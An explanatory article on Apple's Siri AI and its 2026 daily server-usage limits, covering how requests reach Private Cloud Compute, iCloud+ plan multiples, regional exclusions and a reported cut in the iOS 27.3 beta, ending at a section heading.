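# The reported cut to free Siri AI requests in iOS 27.3

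## What Siri AI is and why some requests run on Apple's servers

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, tablets, computers and watches. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 and released it in beta on 14 September with iOS 27, the year's new iPhone operating system. It is part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI features in its operating systems. Siri AI does some of its work on the device and some on servers. Apple limits daily server use but has not published the free allowance. In late November 2026, a developer known as pdfu reported that the test version of iOS 27.3 lowers that allowance from 320 requests a day to 20 per device. How much such a cut would affect someone depends on how often their requests reach a server, which the device determines in the background.

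### What the new Siri does

The older Siri mostly handled single commands, such as setting a timer or calling someone. With Siri AI, users can follow up almost any answer with another question, and a separate Siri app keeps the conversation history. Apple (2026) also described "personal context understanding", which lets the assistant search the user's messages, emails and photos. For example, a user can ask for the restaurant a friend recommended in a text, or for the confirmation number in an old hotel email.

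Siri AI can also use whatever is on the screen. In Apple's example, a user viewing a text message about a potluck asks Siri what to bring, then has it add a recipe to the Notes app. It can carry out other actions across apps, such as drafting an email or editing and sharing a set of photos. It searches the web to answer questions about the wider world, such as the date of the next solar eclipse.

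### The path of a request

The third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM), a family of AI models, does this work. Apple's technical description lists five models and gives the size of the two on-device ones in parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. More parameters usually make a model more capable, but they also take up more memory.

| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
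|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core (3 billion parameters) | On the device | General on-device tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced (20 billion) | On newer devices with at least 12 GB of memory | Expressive voices, more accurate dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's own chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers | Complex reasoning, tasks that use several tools |

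TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026) describes the path of a spoken request, as Apple executives explained it on the day of the announcement. Speech recognition first turns the words into text. Software on the device called the System Orchestrator then builds a prompt, the text that a model receives, and can draw on the device's search index to do so. The orchestrator also chooses the model. If a local model is enough, the answer comes from the device. Otherwise, the prompt goes to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the server system that Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop.

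Unlike most cloud services, PCC is designed so that its operator, Apple, cannot read or keep the data. According to Apple's privacy page of September 2026, the servers use the data only to fulfil the request and keep none of it afterwards. Apple may still record the approximate size of a request, how long it took and which feature sent it, without linking this information to an account.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes how iPhones and Macs connect to these servers, based on reverse-engineering the software involved. The work was done on iOS 26, before Siri AI existed, so details may have changed. In the protocol the paper describes, a device first proves that it may use PCC and receives a credential specific to that user and device. It exchanges the credential for a batch of single-use passes, and Apple limits how fast it issues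 them. The device then sends each encrypted request, with a pass attached, through an outside relay that hides the device's internet address. A gateway checks the pass, and a server decrypts the request and answers it. Cryptography keeps the passes separate from the user's identity, so Apple can limit server use without knowing who sent which request. The study came too early to show whether the daily limits in iOS 27 rely on the same passes.

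Dittmar and colleagues also found that the device does not notify the user when it contacts PCC and has no setting to restrict it to local models. It is hard to guess which requests will leave the device. In their tests, proofreading stayed on the device, while summarizing an email went to a server. Users can turn on the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report in the privacy settings, which logs requests only after they have left the device.

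### Google's part in the models

In January 2026, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said Google's technology would provide "the most capable foundation" for Apple's models, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains How Gemini-Powered Siri Will Work* (2026). In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* confirmed that the company had built the new generation of its models using the technologies behind Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

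That wording leaves open how much Apple's models draw on Gemini. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) describes all five models as distilled from Gemini models that Apple has not specified. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. But The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second go* quotes Amar Subramanya, who leads Apple's AI work, as saying that the models for Apple's own chips were only "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". The Next Web (2026) reported that the new Siri runs on a custom model of 1.2 trillion parameters built on Gemini technology. That number comes from the press, as Apple's technical description gives no parameter count for any server model.

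Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told the June audience that Siri contains "none" of Google's assistant, and Saleem noted in *Apple Rebuilds Siri AI With Models Distilled From Google's Gemini* that no Gemini model runs on the device. Requests for AFM 3 Cloud Pro go to Google's data centers, but Apple controls the PCC software there, and its devices connect only to software that Apple has approved.

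### Why a capable phone still needs servers

Memory is the main reason recent iPhones need help from servers, despite their fast chips. An ordinary language model has to keep all its parameters in working memory while it runs. At half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, 3 billion parameters need about 1.5 GB and 20 billion need about 10 GB. The standard iPhone 17 has 8 GB of memory and the iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB, which the model would have to share with the operating system and open apps.

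Apple found a partial way around this for AFM 3 Core Advanced. The full model sits in flash storage, where space is plentiful, and the phone loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that suit the request. Flash is too slow to swap parameters with every word, so the phone picks a set at the start and changes it only occasionally. Even so, the phone computes with at most 4 billion parameters at a time. A model of 1.2 trillion parameters, if The Next Web's figure is right, would fill about 600 GB at the same compression, or fifty times the memory of an iPhone 17 Pro.

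Apple could put more memory into its devices, but memory chips were expensive in 2026. Apple raised Mac and iPad prices in June because of the cost of these chips, according to Fortune's *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (2026), and Cook compared the market to a "100-year flood".

The size of the model also affects how much text it can take in at once. Apple (2026) compared the two models in a video for developers who want to use them in their own apps. The local model accepts 4,096 units of text, or 8,192 on newer devices with iOS 27, which is very roughly 3,000 or 6,000 English words. The server model accepts 32,768 units, or about 24,000 words, and can also reason, meaning it writes intermediate text before it answers. The local model works offline and has no request limit. These figures are for outside apps, and Siri AI may have different limits.

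Which requests run on Apple's servers also changes over time. When Dittmar and colleagues tested a 2025 version of the Mac system, image generation ran on the device. By September 2026, Apple was sending image descriptions to PCC, where a larger model makes the pictures. Improving an existing feature can therefore increase server traffic.

### What a server request costs

When a model runs locally, it uses the chip and battery of a device the user has already paid for, so extra questions cost Apple nothing. A server request uses electricity, cooling and time on an expensive chip in a data center. Apple has to build or rent that capacity, and it needs more if requests double. According to Dittmar and colleagues, Apple uses the single-use passes to limit requests because PCC is free to users but costly to run.

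Apple's technical accounts of the models and servers don't give the cost of a single request, but the company's finances show that the total cost matters. PYMNTS's *Apple Sees US Consumer Spend Holding Strong Into Holidays* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, linked part of that year's capital spending to building PCC in Apple's own data centers. By July 2026 analysts were asking whether Siri AI would make Apple more capital-intensive. Cook answered on a call that Apple would keep mixing local and server processing while spending more on AI, according to PYMNTS's *Apple’s Record Results Fail to Ease Growth Concerns*. iClarified's *Apple Details Supply Constraints, Memory Costs and Siri AI Plans* noted that he also said on the call that Apple did not yet have a complete plan for the added computing costs.

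Some requests take far more computing than others, depending on the length of the input, the amount of reasoning and the model used. In another developer session, Apple described deep reasoning as giving better responses "in exchange for additional compute". On text, Apple's human graders were roughly 10 percent more satisfied with AFM 3 Cloud Pro, its most demanding model, than with AFM 3 Cloud. That modest gain gives Apple little reason to send easy questions to Cloud Pro.

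Answering one question can also take several trips to the server. Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Mike Rockwell, who runs Siri engineering, asked what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch. Siri AI collected the answer from separate text messages. Rockwell then asked which drinks would go with the food, and Siri AI used Apple's World Knowledge service, which supplies information from the web.

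If a server model handles the first question, it may have to instruct the phone to search the user's messages, which are stored there. The phone then sends the results to the server so the model can write its answer, making two trips for one question. PCC keeps nothing between trips, so the phone has to send the original question again with the search results. The orchestrator could save a trip by including the right messages from the start, but it has fewer chances to do so when a task runs through several apps. This is the usual pattern when a model works with tools, though Apple has not described Siri AI's own exchanges in this detail. It matters for the reported cut because pdfu says the figures pdfu gave are counts of trips to the server, not questions.

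### Devices, iCloud+ and betas

Siri AI needs a fairly recent device. Apple's current requirements for Apple Intelligence start at the iPhone 15 Pro and the iPhone 16, iPads and Macs with an M1 chip, and the Apple Watch Series 9 paired with a supported iPhone. The iPad mini with an A17 Pro chip, the MacBook Neo and the Apple Vision Pro also qualify. In October Apple added a new HomePod mini and a new Apple TV 4K that support Siri AI. TechRepublic's *Siri AI Supported Devices* cites an analyst's estimate that more than half of all iPhones are too old, so demand on the servers could grow a good deal as people replace their phones.

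Devices with 12 GB of memory get the larger local model, but MacRumors' *iPhone 17's 8GB Limit Costs It These Two Siri AI Features* (2026) found that this adds only better voices and dictation. Nothing in Apple's announcement suggests that the more expensive phones send fewer requests to the servers. At launch, Apple did not offer Siri AI on any device in China or on the iPhone and iPad in the European Union.

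iCloud+ is the paid version of iCloud, Apple's online storage service, with plans from 50 GB to 12 TB. People have mostly bought it for backups and photos. Apple now uses it to sell AI as well: most plans come with higher daily limits, as MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* (2026) reported in June. Apple's summaries of home security video follow the same logic. Apple offers them for one camera on the 2 TB plan, two on the 6 TB plan and five on the 12 TB plan.

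A beta is a test version of software. Apple usually gives one to developers first, then to public volunteers, before releasing the finished version to everyone. In this story, the word applies to both Siri AI and iOS 27.3. Siri AI is still labeled a beta even though it comes with the finished iOS 27, so users can expect some flaws. The iOS 27.3 beta is a test version of the whole operating system, and Apple can change anything in it before release, including a usage limit. In June, iPhone in Canada's *Apple Details Siri AI Rollout, Beta Access and Regional Restrictions* (2026) reported a similar warning from Apple that some of the announced Siri AI features could still change.

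## June to October 2026: Apple announces limits without numbers

On the day it announced Siri AI, more than five months before pdfu's report, Apple told users that some AI features would have daily limits. In June it gave image generation as its example of a limited feature, and extra access came with a storage plan. By September it had named Siri AI itself as a limited feature, and that month it wrote that extra access would come "for a fee". None of these statements included a number.

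### June: "most" iCloud+ plans

Apple first announced the limits on 8 June, in the last item under "Availability" in a press release. It said that some features, "including image generation", had daily limits because they relied on powerful server models, and that "most iCloud+ subscription plans" included "increased access" (Apple, 2026). Craig Federighi used almost the same words at WWDC, Apple's annual developer conference, according to iDrop News' *Will Apple Charge for Siri AI?*.

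Image generation was an obvious example, since Apple was moving it to a larger model on its servers. The sentence about limits didn't mention Siri AI, but the word "including" left the list open, and Siri AI also depends on server models. A reader in June could easily have thought that only people who made a lot of pictures would notice the limits.

Reporters also tried to work out which iCloud+ plans Apple meant by "most". Apple sold five in the United States, with monthly prices from $0.99 for 50 GB to $59.99 for 12 TB. The plans in between cost $2.99 (200 GB), $9.99 (2 TB) and $29.99 (6 TB). MacRumors thought that only the cheapest plan might miss out. iDrop News also expected the 50 GB plan to be left out but was unsure about the 200 GB plan, since three plans out of five would already be "most". Extra access would start at $2.99 a month if the 200 GB plan was included and at $9.99 if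 it was not. iDrop News suggested that Apple might not have decided yet, because outside testers had used the software for only a week and Apple still had to see how much load they put on its servers.

### July: Cook links heavy use to iCloud+

Tim Cook held his last earnings call as chief executive on 30 July, a few weeks after Apple opened the iOS 27 beta to the public. *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026) is a transcript of the call. Michael Ng, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, asked what the beta had taught Apple about computing costs and whether iCloud+ could recover some of them. Cook said he expected some people to "want to use it a lot", and that they would have "some kind of upgrade possibilities on iCloud Plus".

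Cook returned to the idea when another analyst asked whether Siri AI would require more capital spending. He said heavy users could move to a higher plan, but the balance between that income and the costs was "a bit uncertain at the moment". Fortune reported that he also called running some requests on the device "sort of a competitive weapon".

In June, Apple had explained the limits only by the demands of server models. Cook's answers added that people who used Siri AI heavily might help pay for it. A company short of server capacity would need limits anyway, so his answers don't show that Apple chose them to sell storage. But Apple did have a profitable business to protect. Services, the division that includes iCloud+, brought in $30.7 billion that quarter, or 28% of Apple's revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 75.6%, compared with 40.1% for products.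 A free assistant that adds costs with each use could reduce that margin.

Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, said the plan "isn't new" and dated from WWDC. He added that 2 TB plans had higher limits for Siri AI. MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27* noted that Apple had not confirmed this. Gurman did not say whether the 200 GB plan would also have higher limits.

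### What commentators expected Apple to charge for

In 2024, Gurman suggested that Apple would eventually sell something like "Apple Intelligence+", and other analysts guessed at a price of about $20 a month, iDrop News recalled. The analysts reasoned that investors would want Apple to recover its spending on PCC. Gurman thought at the time that Apple would, at best, have AI features worth paying for in 2027.

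After the June announcement, he made a more specific forecast in his newsletter. Everything Siri could do before Siri AI would stay free and unlimited, as would the personal context features that run on the device. Conversation, world knowledge and generative features would "eventually get rate limited and then require a fee", as with ChatGPT. This division roughly follows Apple's costs, but it is hard to apply to a question such as who is bringing what to a potluck, because the answer is in messages stored on the phone but Siri may need a server model to work it out. In November Apple made a similar distinction, between everyday and advanced requests.

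iDrop News took the forecast to mean that Apple might charge for higher limits without locking any feature behind a payment. It also doubted that Apple was in a hurry. Apple had reportedly lost billions on its TV service and had repeatedly extended the free period for its satellite features, so the talk of limits might mostly be a way to manage expectations. The satellite comparison is weak, though, because people need a satellite connection only occasionally and may use an assistant all day.

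### September: Apple names Siri AI

At its iPhone event on 9 September, Apple repeated what it had said in June about server models and iCloud+, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple confirms Siri AI launches in English this month*. Apple published new information the same day in a footnote to a press release about health features and in a support document about usage limits. Both texts listed Siri AI first among the limited features. Apple World Today's *There will be a daily usage limit for Siri AI* (2026) quoted the footnote the next day.

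| Apple's statement | Features it named | When limits apply | How to get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, 8 June | Image generation | Now ("have") | Most iCloud+ plans |
| Cook's call, 30 July | Siri AI, without mentioning a limit | Not stated | A larger iCloud+ plan |
| Health footnote, 9 September | Siri AI, photo editing, Image Playground, AFM 3 Cloud in Shortcuts | Now ("are subject to") | A fee, "in the future" |
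| Support document, 9 September | The same, plus AFM 3 Cloud Pro in Shortcuts and outside apps that use PCC | "In the future" | A fee |

Apple's product page is less complete than either September text. Apple puts "Usage limits may apply" under the writing tool and the tool for creating shortcuts in Shortcuts, its app for automating tasks. The notice does not appear under Image Playground, Apple's app for making pictures, which was the clearest case of a usage limit in June.

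Neither September text explained whether people would have to buy a larger iCloud+ plan, as Cook had suggested, or a separate subscription. iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026) listed what was still missing: the start date, the size of the limits, the price and the differences between plans.

Apple gave exact numbers for home cameras in the support document, but not for the AI limits. It wrote that those might vary with the feature, the complexity of the request, demand on the system and "other factors". Read literally, this means there may be no single number to publish. The limit could be lower at a busy hour, or a difficult request could use up more of it than an easy one. Still, Apple could have published a typical figure and explained when it changes.

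### Was there a limit at launch?

The support document is inconsistent about whether limits already existed. In its first sentence, Apple wrote that some features "have usage limits". After listing the features, it wrote, "In the future, Apple will implement usage limits on these". In the health footnote, Apple described the limits in the present tense and used "in the future" only for paid access.

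Apple may have launched Siri AI on 14 September without a daily limit and been warning people that one was coming. The sentence about implementing limits is hard to interpret any other way. The present-tense phrases are compatible with this reading, because companies often write that a service is "subject to" limits they may not be applying yet. Apple also wrote that the new software would bring "enhanced access" to server features, which could describe a generous opening period.

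The other reading is that Apple had a limit from the start, perhaps a high one, and planned stricter or more formal limits later. Some control probably existed, since Apple already rationed the passes for reaching PCC on iOS 26, but Apple might not call that a "usage limit".

The wording favors the first reading but doesn't settle the question. Ordinary use wouldn't have settled it either, because someone who asks ten questions a day can't tell a limit of several hundred from no limit. If pdfu's figure of 320 is right, there was a limit at some point before the cut, though not necessarily on launch day.

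Apple also didn't say how long users would lose access to a feature after reaching a limit. According to the support document, the feature would return "after a time out period". A daily limit might reset at midnight or 24 hours after the first request, and a time-out might end sooner. The document's wording suggests that each feature has its own limit, so making too many pictures wouldn't necessarily stop someone from using Siri AI.

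Taken literally, the same sentence also means that all of Siri AI would stop working at the limit, even for setting a timer. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* described the limits as covering only prompts that need Apple's cloud models. Apple did not confirm until November that simple commands would keep working.

### The Usage Terms

Apple published the support document along with the Apple Intelligence Usage Terms, which people accept by using these features. 9to5Mac's *Apple shares more details about Apple Intelligence usage limits and terms* reported on both texts on 9 September. The terms contain no figures either, but they give Apple a great deal of freedom.

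The first section allows Apple to change the limits, and which features have them, "at any time". When a user reaches a limit, a feature may become unavailable or keep working in a reduced form, which is milder than the time-out in the support document. A later section allows Apple to impose limits "without notice or liability". Anyone who keeps using Apple Intelligence after the terms change accepts the new version. The terms would therefore allow a cut like the one pdfu reported, even if Apple never announced it.

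The terms also prohibit "unreasonable use". This includes fraud and other illegal use, and use that is "excessive" or "automated" or that affects the service for others. Apple judges what is unreasonable by factors such as the number, frequency and complexity of requests, and may slow down, suspend or further limit such use. Because this rule is separate from the ordinary limits, Apple could restrict someone who had not reached a daily limit. The terms make no exception for people who pay.

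The word "automated" is awkward for users of Shortcuts, which Apple provides for automation. Someone could use the app to send every incoming email to AFM 3 Cloud for a summary, which would be both frequent and automated. The terms give no threshold at which this use would become unreasonable.

It is also unclear how Apple would apply the rule, because it designed PCC so that Apple cannot link requests to a person. Single-use passes like those in iOS 26 can cap the number of requests, but judging a person's "patterns of use" or how complex their requests are would seem to require more information. Apple doesn't explain in the terms how it would get that information.

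### Where Siri AI was available

Siri AI launched in English on 14 September, for users aged 13 and over. Other Apple Intelligence features already supported 16 languages, including Danish. On 26 October, Apple announced that Siri AI was available in more languages. Apple had promised French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for that month. MacRumors reported that iOS 27.2 came out the same day and let Siri AI recall earlier conversations.

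In the European Union, Siri AI was available on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset but not on the iPhone or iPad. It was missing from those two because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open up to competitors. Cook said in July that the same rules don't cover the Mac. The Apple Watch didn't have Siri AI either, because it needs a paired iPhone that has it.

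Apple argued in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that regulators wanted it to give any rival assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps. It said it had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rivals could use the same features more safely. According to Apple, the European Commission rejected its plan to launch Siri AI at once and introduce the intermediary over 18 months. The EU blamed Apple for the delay, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Cook later held talks with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, which iClarified's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU* (2026) reported on 1 July. The talks did not produce an agreement in time for the launch.

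As a result, a limit on Siri AI could affect a Mac owner in Paris but not someone there who had only an iPhone. The dispute concerned only Siri AI, so limits on image generation and photo editing could affect both people.

Cook said on the July call that Apple had just received regulatory approval in China for the original Apple Intelligence features, such as removing objects from photos, but that Siri AI would take more work. In October, MacRumors reported that Apple Intelligence would arrive in China in December with iOS 27.3.

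## November 2026: the rules Apple published with the iOS 27.3 beta

On 16 November 2026, Apple released the second beta of iOS 27.3 and rewrote its support document on usage limits. It settled several points that the September version had left open, including that people would get higher limits through their iCloud+ plan and that simple Siri commands would keep working after someone reached the limit. Apple also published a table of what each plan adds, expressed as multiples of a "Standard Device Limit", but gave no number for that limit.

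Hackett (2026), in *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+*, quoted the text and the table the same day. Apple had written in September that it "will implement" limits, and now wrote that it "implements daily usage limits". It also replaced September's vague "fee" with an iCloud+ subscription at the existing prices. Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) noted that Apple had announced no plan sold only for Siri AI.

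The same beta also gave Siri AI access to the user's Health data and to whole web pages in Safari, according to *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026). A question about a long web page may well need a server model, so the update could increase server use at the same time as it introduces the new limits.

### The four categories

Apple sorted the limited features into four categories:

- Siri AI
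- Images, meaning Image Playground and the photo editing tools Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing
- Workflows and automation, meaning the AFM Cloud and AFM Cloud Pro models in Shortcuts
- Outside apps that use Apple's models on Private Cloud Compute

Khan (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence is no longer unlimited* that each device gets a standard daily limit for each category. Features within a category would share that limit, so removing strangers from photos could leave less for Image Playground. All outside apps would also share a limit, so an app that contacts Apple's servers often could use up what another app needs.

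Hackett wrote instead that each device has its own limit per feature. Apple's wording favors Khan's reading, because it places the limits on "these feature categories and other features", though "and other features" leaves room for separate limits on individual features. Apple also kept the list open, as it had in June and September, by writing that the limited features "include, but aren't limited to" those in the four categories.

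Apple also repeated its September warning that limits can vary with the request and the demand on its system, so the standard device limit may not be fixed.

### Everyday and advanced requests

Apple divided Siri AI requests into everyday requests, which always work, and advanced requests, which stop working at the limit. Viticci quoted Apple's examples in *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027*. The everyday ones are "Set a timer for 3 minutes" and "Text Mark that Annika's party is at 123 Main Street." In one of the advanced ones, the user asks Siri to text Mark the address of the party and tell him when they need to leave home to arrive on time.

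Both party requests end with a text message to Mark, but one is advanced because it takes more searching and reasoning. In the everyday version, the user supplies the address and Siri only has to send it. In the advanced version, Siri has to find the address, perhaps in an old message or a calendar entry, find out when the party starts, estimate the journey time and work out a departure time.

Apple's other advanced example is "Add a summary of my San Francisco trip note to this email draft." Siri has to find the note, condense it and put the result into the email on the screen. Dittmar and colleagues had found that an earlier version of Apple's software already sent email summaries to a server. Similarly, the requests Apple calls advanced seem to be roughly those that need a server model.

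Apple's two examples of everyday requests and two of advanced ones don't show how it classifies the cases in between. A user might ask for the date of the next solar eclipse, which takes one short web search, or for the restaurant a friend recommended, which takes one search of their messages. IT之家's *苹果iOS 27.3测试版新增Siri AI每日限额，付费订阅iCloud+可提升2~20倍* (2026), a Chinese report that relays MacRumors, described everyday requests as single-step ones, so both questions could be everyday requests. If Apple instead classifies requests by whether a server model writes the answer, either could be advanced, and the user can't tell beforehand.

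In June, Mark Gurman predicted that personal context features would stay free and unlimited when they run on the device. The party request depends on personal context but still counts as advanced, which fits his prediction only if Siri needs a server to answer it.

According to Hackett, everyday requests such as setting a timer are "outside any usage limits" and don't use up the allowance of advanced requests.

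### What happens at the limit

Apple called the daily limit for Siri AI "generous". Ten days later, pdfu reported a limit of 20 based on an examination of the beta, but Apple has not confirmed that figure. When someone reaches the limit, Siri notifies them and pauses advanced requests until the allowance resets or they move to an eligible iCloud+ plan. According to IT之家, users also get a warning as they approach the limit.

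The assistant falls back to roughly what it was before Siri AI. Velasco (2026), in *Your iPhone Gets a Daily Siri AI Cap Unless You Pay*, expected this to be "a significant downgrade" for people used to conversation. They could still do part of the work themselves, for example by looking up Annika's address and dictating the message to Mark. The fallback is milder than the time-out Apple described in September.

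IT之家, again citing MacRumors, noted that Apple sells no additional access beyond its largest plan, 12 TB, so subscribers on that plan have to wait.

The wait ends around midnight. Khan reported that unused requests do not carry over to the next day and that Apple has special rules for several groups:

- Travelers keep the time zone of their Apple Account's region. For a visitor to Tokyo with a British account, the limit resets at nine in the morning in winter.
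- Families follow the time zone of the person who bought the plan. If that person lives in New York, a daughter at college in California gets a new allowance at nine in the evening.
- People who have not signed in to an Apple Account get a new allowance after about 24 hours.

The rule for signed-out users also shows that the free allowance is tied to the device, because people can use it without an account and therefore without an iCloud plan.

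### What each plan adds

Apple's table has one row for Siri AI and most other limited features, and another for AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts. The prices below are monthly US prices.

| Plan | Price | Siri AI and most limited features | AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Standard device limit | Not available |
| 50 GB | $0.99 | Standard device limit | Not available |
| 200 GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times the standard limit | Available |
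| 2 TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times | Up to 5 times the access |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times the access |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times | Up to 20 times the access |

In June Apple promised more access with "most" iCloud+ plans. The November table gives higher limits to four of the five, including the 200 GB plan, which iDrop News had been unsure about. MacRumors reasoned in *'Apple One' Subscribers Will Receive Two New Perks on iOS 27* (June 2026) that the higher limits should also apply to subscribers of Apple One, a bundle of Apple's services, if they have the Family version, which includes 200 GB, or the Premier version, which includes 2 TB. Under the November table, Family subscribers would then get up to 2 times the standard limit and Premier subscribers up to 5 times.

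Anyone who already pays for 200 GB or more gets the higher limit at no extra cost. For someone who would subscribe only for Siri AI on one phone, the 2 TB plan is the best value. For $9.99, it adds as much as four times the standard limit, or about $2.50 for each multiple added. The same calculation gives $2.99 for the 200 GB plan, $3.33 for the 6 TB plan and $3.16 for the 12 TB plan. These figures assume that subscribers get the full multiple, but Apple promises only "up to" that amount, so they could get less.

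People without a larger plan can use the other features, only less often, but they can't use AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts at all. They can still build a shortcut with AFM Cloud, the less demanding server model, within the standard limit. The multiples in the last column presumably refer to the Cloud Pro access that comes with the 200 GB plan, since the free allowance is zero. Apple gave no number for that access either.

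In the summer, iDrop News speculated that Apple might charge for higher limits without locking any feature behind a payment. Cloud Pro in Shortcuts does require payment, but this affects few people, mainly those who build their own automations and want the strongest model for them. The table's Cloud Pro row covers only Shortcuts, and nothing in the table prevents Siri AI from using Cloud Pro to answer a free user's question.

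### A household with several devices

Each device has its own free allowance, while the extra access comes with the plan. iMore's *I'd be mad about this if I used Siri* (2026) explained that the subscriber's devices and participating family members share the extra access rather than each getting it in full. According to Gizchina, a device uses its free allowance first and then draws on the shared access. IT之家 added that the family uses the shared access on a first-come, first-served basis.

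A household of two parents and a teenager might have three iPhones and an iPad. Without a larger plan, each device has its own standard limit for Siri AI, and no device can use another's allowance. A parent who reaches the limit on a phone can continue on the iPad.

Now one parent buys the 2 TB plan. A single device can reach up to five times its standard limit. Its own free allowance is one of those five, so the plan adds as many as four standard limits for the family to share. If the teenager uses three by dinner time, both parents have to share the last one, on top of whatever remains on their own devices.

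A household with *n* devices and a plan with the multiple *m* gets a total of at most *n* + *m* − 1 standard limits. The table shows this maximum for the family with four devices.

| Plan | Most that one device can use | Most that all four can use together |
|---|---|---|
| Free or 50 GB | 1 standard limit | 4 standard limits |
| 200 GB | 2 | 5 |
| 2 TB | 5 | 8 |
| 6 TB | 10 | 13 |
| 12 TB | 20 | 23 |

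The "up to 2 times" of the 200 GB plan is true for one person with one phone. For this family, the plan raises the total from four to five, an increase of 25 percent. With eight devices, the increase would be 12.5 percent. The larger plans lose less of their advantage in a family. The 12 TB plan gives the four devices almost six times their free total.

A second device, such as an iPad, adds as many extra requests as the 200 GB plan does, because it has its own standard limit. A person can use the plan's extra requests on any device, but can use the iPad's only on the iPad.

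This calculation assumes that the multiple includes the device's own allowance, as "up to 5× Standard Device Limit" naturally means. According to IT之家's *iOS 27.3前瞻苹果AI限额* (2026), pdfu likewise described the 2 TB plan as a standard allowance plus four times as much again. pdfu also described separate pools for the device, the account and the family, with the device's pool used first. Apple's published rules distinguish only the device's allowance from the shared access. If each family member also had their own pool, the household's total could be higher than in the table, but such pools would be hard to reconcile with iMore's explanation.

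### Where a larger plan doesn't raise the Siri AI limit

Apple doesn't offer increased Siri AI access through iCloud+ in Brazil, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. A British subscriber who pays for 12 TB gets the same Siri AI limit as someone with free iCloud, and after reaching it can only wait until midnight or switch to another device. In the EU, the exclusion matters mainly to people with a Mac or a Vision Pro, because Siri AI isn't available there on the iPhone or iPad.

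AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* reported on 18 November that Apple gave no reason for excluding Brazil and the UK from the higher limits. TecStudio's *Brasil e Reino Unido ficam sem limite extra da Siri AI* (2026) added that Apple had not indicated whether the exclusion was temporary. It also cited 9to5Mac's theory that the decision had to do with regulators in both countries, with whom Apple has been in dispute, but noted that this was only a guess. A few days later, AppleInsider's *Sunday Reboot* (2026) accused Apple of "pettiness" toward the UK while admitting that Apple's reason was entirely unclear.

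The theory is plausible for the EU, where Apple had already kept Siri AI off the iPhone because of the Digital Markets Act. The wording of the exclusion also fits this theory slightly better than it fits a shortage of servers. As iMore and TecStudio report it, the exclusion covers Siri AI but not image generation, which also runs on Apple's servers, and a shortage would have given Apple reason to exclude both. But a dispute with regulators doesn't explain why Apple would offer Siri AI in Britain and refuse only to raise the limit for paying customers there. Apple may have legal or commercial reasons that it hasn't made public.

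Read literally, the exclusion would still allow a British subscriber with a larger plan to make more pictures in Image Playground.

### "2027 software releases"

Apple's revised document begins with the phrase "Starting with the 2027 software releases", which is easy to misread. Under a headline that included "Daily Usage Limits for 2027", Viticci wrote that Apple would cap Siri AI in 2027, as if the limits were due in the new year.

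Apple was almost certainly referring to the version number. iOS 27 and the systems that accompany it came out in September 2026 but are numbered for the following year. Apple had used the same phrase in the September version of the document to introduce features that reached users within days. Reading it as the calendar year also makes little sense in the November sentence, which describes Siri AI as free starting with the 2027 releases, because people had already been using it for free for two months.

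Apple's next sentence is also ambiguous about what starts with iOS 27.3. Apple wrote that some features have limits, with more access for people on eligible iCloud+ plans, "starting with the 27.3 release". The quoted phrase could apply to both the limits and the increased access, or only to the increased access. AppleInsider's *Siri AI daily usage limits and fees will launch with iOS 27.3* (2026) and Gizchina applied it to both, while Khan applied it only to the increased access. On Khan's reading, people with iOS 27.2 could already have a daily limit but no way to raise it, which would fit pdfu's report of a higher limit before the cut.

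### From beta to release

Apple issued a revised second beta on 19 November and the third on 30 November, according to Levytam's *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 Beta 3 and iPadOS 27.3 Beta 3* (2026). Public testers received the third beta a day later. Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) described it as a quiet build, and AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) described it as close to the final version.

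On 7 December, Apple gave developers the release candidate, the version it intends to publish unless it finds a serious fault. Van Genabith (2026), in *Apple verteilt iOS 27.3 und Co. als Release Candidate*, expected the final release in the week of 14 December. He reported no change to the rules and wrote that the new limits would apply from iOS 27.3. He still found them hard to understand three weeks after Apple had published its table. He noted that some beta testers had already reached their daily limit after a few fairly simple requests.

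## The reported figures: from 320 requests to 20

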